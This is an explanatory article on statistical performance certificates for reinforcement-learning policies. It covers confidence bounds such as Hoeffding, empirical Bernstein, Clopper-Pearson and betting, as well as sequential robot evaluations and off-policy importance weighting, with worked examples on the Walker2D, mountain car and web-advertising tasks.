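# Statistical performance certificates for deep neural network policies: how tight they are and how much data they need

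## What a performance certificate promises

A statistical performance certificate is a bound on how well an automated decision-maker will perform on average. An engineer computes it from a finite amount of data, and it is wrong with at most a small probability that the engineer chose beforehand. The decision-makers come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial, error and reward. Many are neural networks with a few thousand to many billions of parameters, and inspecting those parameters is a poor way to predict how a network will behave. Engineers compute certificates from recorded behaviour instead. For a large network, however, the bound might be too loose, or need too much data, to help anyone make a decision.

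### A walking robot and its policy

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a standard simulated robot that has to learn to walk. It is a flat figure with two legs. At each step, which lasts 0.008 seconds, its controller receives 17 numbers (the height of the torso, joint angles and speeds) and returns six torques for the leg joints. The run ends when the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian, and otherwise after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds).

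The policy is the rule that turns the 17 numbers into six. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines a policy as a rule for deciding what actions to take. The rule may be deterministic, or it may give each action a probability and draw one at random. A deep policy uses a neural network to compute the result, so the rule depends on the network's weights. A small network for the walker, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has about 5,700 weights.

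A complete run is called a rollout, or trajectory, and its total reward is its return. At each step, the walker earns 1 point if it is still upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. If it stays up for the whole run at 3 metres per second, its return is a little under 4,000. Theorists usually rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this by subtracting the smallest possible return, then dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest. The walker has no official top speed, so whoever certifies it has to choose the upper limit. One way is to count every return above 5,000 as 5,000. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the real one.

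Returns vary from run to run because the walker starts each time in a slightly different posture and the policy may choose its actions at random. Certification concerns the expected return J(π) of a policy π, which is the value that the average return approaches as the number of rollouts grows. We can't observe J(π) directly because we can only run the policy a finite number of times.

### The formal promise

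A certificate is a number L, computed from data, for which

Pr(J(π) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the allowed probability of error, for example 0.05. Where the quantity of interest is a cost, such as energy used or limits broken, the engineer wants a ceiling instead of a floor. Writing C(π) for the expected cost, the mirror form is

Pr(C(π) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this second form to language models. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) computed both forms from the same 10,000 rollouts of a simulated four-legged walker. The walker's average cost in those rollouts was 29.67, and the certified upper bound was 44.67.

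The probability in these formulas comes from L, which varies with the batch of rollouts, while J(π) is fixed but unknown. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each record their own batch for the same walker and compute a bound with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them will get a bound above the true J(π). Each laboratory's bound is either true or false, and the people there cannot tell which. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), call the meaning of this probability a common point of confusion and interpret it the same way, as the frequency of bad results over many complete data sets.

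According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language companion to that article, guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty because finite data never rule out harm completely, so a learning algorithm that had to be certain would be unable to act.

The formula also assumes that the engineer fixed the policy before collecting the test data. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) state that their bounds hold for fixed policies over independently sampled test episodes. If the engineer picks the policy because it did well on those same episodes, the formula no longer applies.

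The certificate bounds average performance and does not guarantee the result of any single rollout. Suppose one walker has a rescaled return of 0.5 in every run, while another falls at once in half of its runs, for a return near 0, and walks perfectly in the other half. Both have J(π) of about 0.5, so a lower bound of 0.45 is true of both. Someone who cares about falls should therefore score each rollout 1 if the robot stayed up and 0 if it fell, which makes J(π) the probability of staying up. GS and colleagues did something similar for their four-legged walker, counting a rollout as failed if it ended early or accumulated too much safety cost. They saw 81 failures in 10,000 rollouts and certified a failure rate of at most 1.04 per cent. Other papers bound something other than the average. *StepCOPS* (2026) gives a lower bound on the lower tail of a language model's results, and *How Generalizable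 Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of a robot's performance.

A certified failure rate involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. GS and colleagues worked at 90 per cent confidence and accepted a policy only if its certified failure rate was at most 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is the risk of failure that the operator will tolerate in use. The 90 per cent confidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that the certified rate is lower than the true one. More data can bring the certified rate closer to the true rate, but it doesn't change how often the robot fails.

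Nor does the promise reach beyond the conditions that produced the data. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they had to assume a stationary world, one whose starting conditions and responses stay as they were. The four-legged walker shows how much hangs on this. Its average return was 2,863 with clean sensors. When GS and colleagues added random noise to its sensor readings, at an intensity of 5 per cent of their range, the average fell to −45 and the robot failed in 91 per cent of runs. A floor computed from the clean runs was perfectly valid for clean runs. (They computed separate bounds for each noise level, which is the honest way to widen the claim.)

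### Valid, tight and useless

A bound is tight if it is close to the true value. It is vacuous if it is no better than what was known without data, such as a lower bound of 0 on a return that always lies between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the bound holds, and a valid method has coverage of at least 1 − δ.

High coverage alone does not make a bound useful. A method that always outputs L = 0 has 100 per cent coverage, and one that randomly outputs 0 nineteen times in twenty and 1 otherwise satisfies the definition at δ = 0.05. Neither uses the data, so neither tells us anything about the policy. Coverage far above the target usually means the bound is looser than necessary. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues computed 95 per cent lower bounds in 100,000 trials, drawing samples of 20 to 2,000 from a skewed distribution with a known mean. The bound from a concentration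 inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample average can stray from the true mean, never failed. A bound from the bootstrap, which resamples the data to imitate fresh draws, failed in about 5 per cent of trials, as δ allows. The concentration bound is safe without further assumptions but usually gives a lower L than the bootstrap, whose error rate is not guaranteed on other problems.

Comparing two of the robots that GS and colleagues tested gives a real example of a certificate that is valid but useless. Each bound on return is based on 10,000 rollouts.

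| Robot | Average return | Certified floor on return | Observed failure rate | Certified ceiling on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 2,863 | 2,563 | 0.81% | 1.04% |
| Goal-reaching robot | 21.7 | −278 | 2.87% | 3.28% |

In both rows, the floor is 300 points below the average return. For the walker, that is about a tenth of its average return, and a floor of 2,563 is still useful to an operator. For the goal-reaching robot, a floor of −278 is useless because it does not separate a working controller from a broken one. With heavy sensor noise, the same robot failed in 67 per cent of runs and still averaged about 1 point, well above that floor.

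The 300-point margin comes from the concentration inequality, not from the networks, which both have two hidden layers of 64 units and were trained with the same algorithm. The inequality sets the margin at a fixed fraction of the range of returns that the engineer declares possible. With 10,000 rollouts and the confidence level used here, that fraction is 1.5 per cent, which implies a declared range of 20,000 points for each robot. The walker's returns are large relative to that range, but the other robot's are tiny. Failure rates can only lie between 0 and 1, so the same rollouts give tight bounds on them for both robots. A narrower range that still contained every possible return would have given the second robot a useful lower bound on its return without any extra rollouts.

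### From data to a released policy

So far the policy was given in advance. More often, an engineer has data and wants to use it to produce a new policy with a certificate. The common procedure has four steps. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded rollouts of the walker's current controller, and a replacement must have an expected return of at least 0.6.

1. Divide the data. Thomas and colleagues in 2015 put one fifth into a training part, here 200 rollouts, and held out the other 800.
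2. Use the training part, in any way at all, to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the bound L for that candidate on the held-out data alone.
4. Release the candidate if L is at least 0.6. Otherwise return no new policy, an outcome labelled No Solution Found.

Steps 3 and 4 together are the safety test. Splitting the data in step 1 keeps the search in step 2 from invalidating that test. Suppose the engineer tried two policies on the same data and kept whichever passed. Each test can go wrong with probability δ, so the chance of releasing a bad policy can reach 2δ. With 20 policies and δ = 0.05, this upper bound is 1, and training a network searches through far more than 20 policies. If the engineer tests only one candidate on the held-out data, the bound stays at δ, however many policies the search considered and however many weights it adjusted.

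Thomas and colleagues later made this procedure part of a general framework. The definition appeared first in Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, and then in the *Science* article. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm a produces from them, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where any value above zero is unacceptable. For the walker, g(π) = 0.6 − J(π). The user chooses g and δ, and the algorithm's designer must ensure that the inequality holds. If the designer relies on a reasonable approximation, such as treating an average as normally distributed, Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. The approximation gives a tighter bound from the same data, but the error rate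 may exceed δ.

This inequality covers every run of the algorithm, including those in which it refuses to release a policy. A refusal cannot count as an error because it releases nothing, so an algorithm that always refuses is Seldonian. The inequality also does not imply that 95 per cent of released policies are good. If the training method is so poor that every candidate misses the requirement, the safety test can still pass up to one in twenty of them by chance, and every released policy will be bad. The refusal rate is therefore worth knowing alongside δ.

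### Fresh rollouts or logged data

Step 3 can use fresh rollouts, which are runs of the candidate itself, or logged data, which are runs of another policy (the behaviour policy) recorded before the candidate existed.

Fresh rollouts sample the certified performance directly, so their average return estimates J(π) with no correction. The engineer only needs to run the network, not examine its internals. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) certify policies on tasks absent from training. They point out that the number of samples they need depends on the chosen confidence and not on the number of state or action dimensions. It also does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

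But someone has to run the candidate policy. In a simulator, 10,000 runs are feasible. On physical robots, Vincent and colleagues note, the expense limits users to a small number. Runs can also cause harm. One application in the *Science* article is a policy that sets insulin doses before meals for a person with type 1 diabetes, where too large a dose can bring blood sugar dangerously low. The sensible source of data there is the record of the current treatment. In simulated trials, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues found safe improvements using one to five months of such records.

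Logged returns, though, belong to the wrong policy. To say anything about the candidate, the engineer has to correct for the difference, either with importance weights, which count a logged rollout more heavily the likelier its actions are under the candidate, or with a learned model of what the candidate's actions would lead to. Now the bound depends on how far the two policies differ, across up to 1,000 steps and six torques in the walker's case. A long run or a many-jointed robot, harmless to a certificate from fresh rollouts, can ruin one from logged data even if the network is small. Where the behaviour policy never went, there is nothing to reweight. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of high-confidence guarantees, treats this as the binding limit on learning from logged data, and shows that poor support in the data can make a guarantee vacuous however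 simple the problem is. (Steier's word for such support is "coverage", which has nothing to do with how often a bound holds.)

If an engineer has only the log, step 1 also reduces the training data, because held-out rollouts can't be used for training. An engineer who can run the candidate can train on every existing record and collect the test data afterwards.

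## Certifying with fresh rollouts: how many are needed

To certify a policy from fresh rollouts, the engineer freezes the network's weights, runs the policy n times from freshly drawn starting conditions and computes the bound from the n returns.

### Why the size of the network drops out

The network is fixed and each start is drawn afresh, so the returns are independent draws from a single distribution with mean J(π). Bounding such a mean is an old problem in statistics. The bound depends on n, δ, and the range and variance of the returns, regardless of what process generated them.

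Network size can therefore matter only indirectly, since a different network may have more variable returns and a large one is slower to run. A policy with 5,700 weights and one with seven billion need the same number of rollouts for the same margin if their returns are equally variable. Vincent and colleagues require only that the performance measurements be independent and identically distributed, meaning that no rollout influences another and all rollouts are drawn from the same distribution.

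A simulator with properly random starts meets this condition easily, but a laboratory may not. Vincent and colleagues give the example of light that changes between rollouts as the sun sets, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that shared setups and operators and continuous operation can all make trials correlated. The condition applies only to whole rollouts, because consecutive steps within a rollout are strongly correlated. So 100 rollouts of 1,000 steps each supply 100 usable numbers, not 100,000.

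Network weights affect the bound again if the engineer trains something on the test returns. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) trained policies for five simulated robots, including the walker, then froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes. They used those episodes to train further networks that predict the policy's return, and certified the prediction error at δ = 0.025. Because the predictors learned from the test episodes, the certificate needed a PAC-Bayes bound, which accounts for that learning. An operator can learn from this certificate how predictable the walker's return is, but not how well it walks. The 100 returns and the formulas below are enough to compute a lower bound on the average return.

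### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest bound uses only the range. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963. For n independent returns in [0,1] with average X̄, the floor is

L = X̄ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The betting bounds further on reuse this proof. Hoeffding showed that if a return X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean J, then exp(λ(X − J) − λ²/8) has an expected value of at most 1, for any λ. The product of these quantities over n independent rollouts therefore also has an expected value of at most 1. Since the product is never negative, it stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ; otherwise its expected value would exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives an upper limit on X̄ − J, and setting λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n) minimizes that limit and gives the formula.

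With δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 takes 150 rollouts, a margin of 0.05 takes 600, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many rollouts. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra rollouts because the number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies it by only 2.3.

A wide declared range made the goal-reaching robot's floor useless. Widening the range also increases the number of rollouts needed for a given margin. With the walker's return capped at 5,000 points, 600 rollouts give a margin of 250 points. With a cap of 10,000, the same 600 rollouts give a margin of 500 points, and reducing it to 250 would take 2,400 rollouts.

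To pass a safety test with a requirement of 0.6 and 600 rollouts, a policy's average return has to reach 0.65. A policy whose true expected return is exactly 0.65 will do so only about half the time. To have a good chance of passing, an engineer needs either a policy that comfortably exceeds the requirement or more rollouts than the margin alone suggests.

### Using the spread of the returns

Hoeffding's margin is the same for a walker that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 in every run as for one that scores either 0 or 1. The empirical Bernstein inequality makes use of the difference. In Maurer and Pontil's version, V is the sample variance of the n returns and the floor is

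L = X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The formula needs no further assumptions. It estimates the variance from the same rollouts, so the engineer doesn't have to know the true variance. The 2 inside the logarithms accounts for the chance that this estimate is too low.

With 600 rollouts and a standard deviation of 0.1 (V = 0.01), the variance term is 0.011 and the last term is 0.014, so the empirical Bernstein margin is about 0.025, compared with 0.050 for Hoeffding's. If the returns varied as much as possible (half of them 0 and half 1), the empirical Bernstein margin would be 0.070, larger than Hoeffding's. The two margins are equal at 600 rollouts when the standard deviation is about 0.32. With 51 rollouts or fewer, the last term makes the empirical Bernstein margin larger than Hoeffding's even if every return is identical. The engineer should choose between the two bounds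 before seeing the test returns. Computing both and keeping the higher floor is valid only if each is computed with half of δ.

Student's t bound is tighter than either:

L = X̄ − t · s / √n,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and large n. It assumes that the average return follows a normal distribution. That is nearly true when n is large, and can be badly wrong when n is small.

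| Margin | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein, standard deviation 0.1 | Student's t, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 117 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 261 | 13 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 | 820 | 70 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | about 2,110 | 273 |

*Rollouts needed for a given margin below the average return, for returns in [0,1] and δ = 0.05.*

The t bound in the last column is unreliable when failures are rare, despite its attractive figures. Suppose the walker scores 0.9 in 95 per cent of its runs and falls at once, for a return of 0, in the other 5 per cent. Its expected return is 0.855. There is a 36 per cent chance that 20 rollouts include no falls. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and the t bound gives a floor of 0.9, which is false. A bound with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent is therefore wrong more than a third of the time. From the same 20 returns, Hoeffding's floor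 would be 0.63 and the empirical Bernstein floor 0.45, both of which are correct.

Thomas and colleagues included the t bound in their 2015 test on skewed data, where it was conservative. Its error rate was below 5 per cent at 20 samples and rose towards 5 per cent as the sample size grew. Their distribution had a long tail of unusually high values. A robot that usually works and occasionally fails has a long tail of low values instead, and a sample that misses those failures makes the lower bound too high, so their result gives little assurance that the t bound is safe for such a robot.

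A bound as tight as Student's t interval, with Hoeffding's guarantee, would be useful for small samples. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proposes an interval for fewer than 30 samples that performs about as well as t without assuming normality, but its guarantee was still a conjecture when the paper appeared.

### Successes, failures and rare failures

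If each rollout either succeeds or fails, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the engineer can compute the bound exactly. When the policy succeeds in k of n rollouts, the Clopper–Pearson floor is the success rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of exactly δ. If the true rate were any lower, that probability would be less than δ. The calculation again requires independent rollouts and an unchanging success rate, with n fixed in advance.

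When every rollout succeeds, the lower bound on the success rate is δ^(1/n). For 20 successes in 20 trials, that is 86.1 per cent at δ = 0.05. *Physical AI* gives 83.2 per cent for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which assigns only 0.025 of the error probability to the lower bound. Certificates are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

Vincent and colleagues tested a real robot arm that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, controlled by a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from a random signal. The policy succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts with unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, and in 4 of 50 with a second red object in view. The 95 per cent lower confidence bounds on the success rate are 0.641 and 0.035, so an operator who needs a 60 per cent success rate could accept the policy in the first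 setting. Hoeffding's inequality would have given 0.587 from the same 38 successes and the policy would have been rejected, which shows that the choice of bound can decide the outcome when there are only a few dozen trials.

Their bound is a slightly tighter variant of Clopper–Pearson. Because the number of successes is a whole number, Clopper–Pearson's error rate is usually below δ rather than exactly δ. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the error rate exactly δ but means that two engineers with identical data can report different floors. For the 38 successes the gain is negligible, as both methods give about 0.64. For the 4 successes their bound gives 0.035, while Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.028.

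They also checked the bounds in simulation. For each of five tasks, they computed 100 bounds, using 40 rollouts per bound, and between 90 and 97 of them held. A count of 90 is a little low for a 95 per cent bound, but with only 100 bounds per task, one such result among five is unremarkable.

The exact bound is most useful for certifying failure rates. If n rollouts produce no failure, the certified upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at δ = 0.05. Certifying a rate below 1 per cent therefore takes 299 rollouts without a failure, and certifying one below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. For the 1 per cent bound, empirical Bernstein would need 862 rollouts without a failure and Hoeffding about 15,000. Each failure increases the number of rollouts needed.

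| Failure rate to rule out | No failure seen | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

*Rollouts needed to certify a failure rate below the figure on the left, at δ = 0.05.*

A policy that meets the required failure rate can still fail the test. If the limit is 1 per cent and the policy's true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 rollouts without a failure. Even at a true rate of 0.1 per cent, about one in four sets of 299 rollouts will include a failure. On a physical robot that needs five minutes per trial, 299 trials take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250. Certifying failure rates much below 0.1 per cent with fresh hardware trials is therefore hardly practical, whatever the size of the network.

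### Stopping early

Each row of the table is correct for a number of rollouts fixed beforehand. If an engineer plans 299 rollouts, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 in the hope of no more, the policy gets a second chance to pass. When the true failure rate is 1 per cent, this procedure has a 7.6 per cent probability of a wrongful pass instead of 5. Allowing a further extension to 628 raises it to 9.3 per cent. Someone who recomputed Hoeffding's floor after every rollout indefinitely would be certain to get a false one eventually.

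Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of two policies in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* They repeated a standard test designed for a fixed sample size as the results came in, and found more false positives than the test allows. Fixing n in advance avoids the problem but wastes trials, because even an obviously good or bad policy has to complete every planned trial.

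Betting offers a way out. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe the calculation as a game. Suppose the engineer wants to show that the walker's expected return is above 0.6. The engineer starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each rollout the engineer chooses a stake λ, and after seeing the return X multiplies the money by

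1 + λ(X − 0.6).

Returns above 0.6 make money and returns below it lose money. If the true expected return is 0.6 or less, no choice of stakes makes a profit on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So when the money reaches 20 (for δ = 0.05), the engineer can stop and declare that the policy has passed. The engineer can safely check after every rollout because the bound covers the whole sequence of rollouts.

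With a stake of λ = 1, a return of 0.8 multiplies the money by 1.2, so 17 such returns bring it past 20. Hoeffding's inequality would need 38 rollouts with the same average. If the walker falls once and scores 0, the money shrinks to 0.4 of what it was, and the engineer needs five more good runs to make up for it. A larger stake gets past 20 sooner when returns are good, but loses more when the walker falls. At the largest permitted stake, 1/0.6, eleven good returns are enough, but a single score of 0 leaves no money, and later returns can't restore it. The engineer may change the stake between rollouts, as long as each stake depends only on earlier rollouts.

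To get a floor instead of a yes or no, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas play the game against every possible mean at once. They rule out a mean when the money bet against it reaches the threshold, and the floor is the lowest mean that remains. Hoeffding's proof has the same structure but uses an exponential in place of the multiplier above. When the candidate mean is the true one, the multiplier averages exactly 1 and the exponential averages at most 1, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas identify as one source of the looseness in Hoeffding's bound. Bernstein's interval is also a special case of betting, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023).

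Betting can therefore also help an engineer who doesn't plan to stop early. In one of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, with values averaging 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, the betting intervals were narrower than both the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals at fixed sample sizes. The method also assumes slightly less, since the returns need not be fully independent as long as each has the same expected value whatever happened in earlier rollouts.

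A test that allows trials to continue forever needs more of them to reach a decision than one with a fixed maximum. Snyder and colleagues argue that robot laboratories always have some maximum in mind, and their 2025 method, STEP, makes use of it. The evaluator declares the maximum, and a computer works out in advance whether to stop or continue at every possible tally of successes. The rule spreads the permitted error evenly over the planned trials. In a simulated task where one policy succeeded 40 per cent of the time and the other 56 per cent, STEP decided after 131 trials per policy, while a betting-style method took 192.

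### What laboratories learn from a few dozen trials

Robot papers commonly report very small samples. *HAF-VLA* (2026), on a controller for humanoid robots, uses ten real rollouts per method and task. Three successes in ten give a 95 per cent interval from 11 to 60 per cent, and the paper says that such intervals are not evidence of significant differences. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty at about ±30 percentage points for ten trials near a 50 per cent success rate, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about single tasks.

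Thirty trials can be plenty if the difference is large. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), the new method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 real attempts and its best rival in 11 of 30. The 95 per cent intervals, 66.4 to 92.7 per cent and 21.9 to 54.5 per cent, do not overlap. (Both this paper and *HAF-VLA* use the Wilson interval, an approximation without a strict guarantee. The exact interval for 25 of 30 is slightly wider, from 65.3 to 94.4.)

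The 2025 experiments by Snyder and colleagues show how quickly the cost rises as the gap narrows.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill: unfamiliar and familiar objects (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Folding a towel: early and late stage of training (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: Octo and OpenVLA (real) | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
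| Putting an eggplant in a basket: two sizes of Octo (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |

*The permitted error was 5 per cent for the real tasks and 1 per cent for the simulated one. Ranges reflect different declared maximums.*

Octo and OpenVLA are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The carrot test treats them the same way, although the version of Octo used has 93 million parameters and OpenVLA has seven billion. The test reached no decision because the eight-point gap between them is small. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would have taken a budget of about 500 trials per policy, ten times the usual number. In the towel test, the 50 trials for each policy repeated five chosen starting positions ten times each, so the result is weaker evidence about other positions.

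Comparing two policies is harder than certifying one, because both success rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60 per cent policy from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing that a 70 per cent policy beats a fixed requirement of 60 per cent takes roughly 150 trials of that policy alone, with a one-sided test and the same chance of detection. Engineers who only need a floor on one policy's success rate can therefore save trials by not ranking policies. Vincent and colleagues get both a floor and a ranking when the gap between two policies is wide enough. They compute a floor for one policy and a ceiling for the other, each at 97.5 per cent confidence, and conclude that the first policy is better if its floor is above the other's ceiling.

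Richer scores reduce the number of trials. A robot that completes five of six subtasks has done better than one that never moved, but a success rate counts both as failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, apply the betting idea to graded scores: the evaluator runs both policies, and the money grows when the new one scores higher. They re-analysed five real tasks for which an earlier study had run 50 trials per policy, 500 in all. With success or failure as the score, STEP would have needed 376 trials and left three of the tasks undecided. With partial credit, their method needed 286 and left one undecided. (The older betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas did slightly better still on these tasks, with 260.)

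The 2026 study also covers the walker, where choosing between policies from two standard learning algorithms took 22 rollouts of each. For a much simpler robot, a pole balanced on a cart, separating the same two algorithms took 267, because their policies performed similarly and their returns varied widely.

With partial credit, however, the certificate bounds the robot's average progress rather than its success rate. A lower bound of 0.7 on average progress does not mean that the robot finishes the job at least 70 per cent of the time. If only finished jobs count, the engineer has to certify the success rate, which takes more trials.

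*AnyRank* (2026) extends these methods by using sequential tests to rank several policies, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) does so by adding simulated rollouts to a small number of real ones. The benefit of simulation depends on how closely it matches the real robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a scheme that pairs real trials with simulated ones and corrects for the simulator's errors. The scheme needs up to a quarter fewer real trials, but only if the paired results correlate strongly.

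## Certifying from logged data with importance weights

When running the candidate is too costly or too dangerous, the engineer has to certify it from rollouts of another policy, called the behaviour policy. Importance weights make this possible without a model of the environment. The log must record, for every step, the situation, the action and the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to that action. The engineer then feeds each logged situation to the candidate's network to get the probability that the candidate would have chosen the same action.

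### The importance-weighted return

Suppose the behaviour policy b produced a rollout with situations s₁, …, s_T, actions a₁, …, a_T and return R. The importance weight of that rollout for a target policy π is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)],

and wR is its importance-weighted return.

The probability of a complete rollout is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment responds in the same way to both policies, so its factors cancel, and w is simply the probability of the rollout under π divided by its probability under b. Averaging over everything that b might do gives

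E[wR] = Σ Pr_b(τ) · [Pr_π(τ) / Pr_b(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr_π(τ) R(τ) = J(π),

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts τ. The weighted return is therefore an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, although the candidate never ran.

Suppose a policy makes a single decision, where action A returns 1 and action B returns 0. The behaviour policy chooses A with probability 1/4, and the candidate policy chooses it with probability 3/4. A logged A therefore has weight 3, and a logged B has weight 1/3. The weighted return is 3 for A and 0 for B, so its expected value over the logged data is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, which is the candidate's true expected return.

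The weighted returns of separate rollouts are independent, so the bounds for fresh rollouts apply with wR in place of R. The number of network weights still does not appear in the bounds. A policy with seven billion parameters that gives nearly the same probabilities as the behaviour policy has importance weights near 1, while a ten-parameter policy that behaves differently can have very large ones. The range does change, because a return lies between 0 and 1 but a weighted return can be as large as the largest possible weight.

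### Mountain car: a billion-fold range

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) measured this problem on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They used 100,000 rollouts of 20 steps from a mediocre policy to certify a slightly altered one. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316.

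| Bound | 95% floor on the return | Range that enters the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | largest possible weighted return |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | largest possible weighted return |
| Anderson | 0.055 | largest observed weighted return |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 | a cap chosen by the engineer |

With 100,000 fresh rollouts, Hoeffding's floor would have been 0.004 below the average. Here it is almost six million below, even though the quantity it bounds cannot be negative. The margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return. Thomas and colleagues calculated that maximum by searching for the largest ratio of action probabilities at any single step and assuming that it occurred at all 20 steps. They report about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, but their Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein floors both imply about 1.5 billion. The printed figure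 is therefore probably a little too high, though both floors would be useless with either value.

A ratio of only 2.9 per step is enough to produce a maximum weight of 1.5 billion over 20 steps. With that maximum, reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.1 would take about 3 × 10²⁰ rollouts. Empirical Bernstein divides the range by n instead of √n, but would still need about 130 billion rollouts.

Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of observed values, so it does not depend on the theoretical maximum. It allows for the sample containing too many large values, which with 100,000 rollouts amounts to setting the largest 0.43 per cent of them to zero. The floor then falls from 0.191 to 0.055, so about 430 of the 100,000 rollouts supplied some 70 per cent of the estimate. Importance-weighted estimates typically depend on a few rollouts in this way. A small log will usually miss such influential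 rollouts, making the estimate too low.

### Truncation

Thomas and colleagues' bound caps each weighted return X at c, replacing it with Y = min(X, c). Y is never more than X, so its mean is at most J(π), and any valid lower bound on that mean is also a lower bound on J(π). Since Y lies between 0 and c, the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with a range of c instead of 1.5 billion.

A high cap leaves the range large, but a low one lowers the average too much. On mountain car the best cap was about 100, which affects only a few extreme rollouts. The engineer must choose the cap without looking at the rollouts used to compute the bound, or the bound's error rate could exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore used one twentieth of the log to predict which cap would give the highest floor and computed the floor from the rest, a scheme they call ad hoc. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation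 and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) describes tuning the cap as a hard problem without good practical solutions. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) derives a cap from the sample size by minimizing an upper bound on the estimation error.

Thomas and colleagues also tried their bound on web advertising, using a simulator they trained on visitor data from a large company's website. In each 20-step rollout, the policy repeatedly chose between two classes of advertisement based on 31 numbers describing the visitor. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per rollout, and a new one proposed by a learning algorithm earned about 0.086.

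With two million logged rollouts, the truncated bound certified that the new policy would average at least 0.077 clicks, just above the old policy's average. Three million more rollouts raised the lower bound to 0.0803. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a lower bound above −22 clicks. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so millions of rollouts were practical to collect. But the decision to collect three million more came after looking at the first result, so each bound would have needed a smaller δ to keep the total error probability at 5 per cent.

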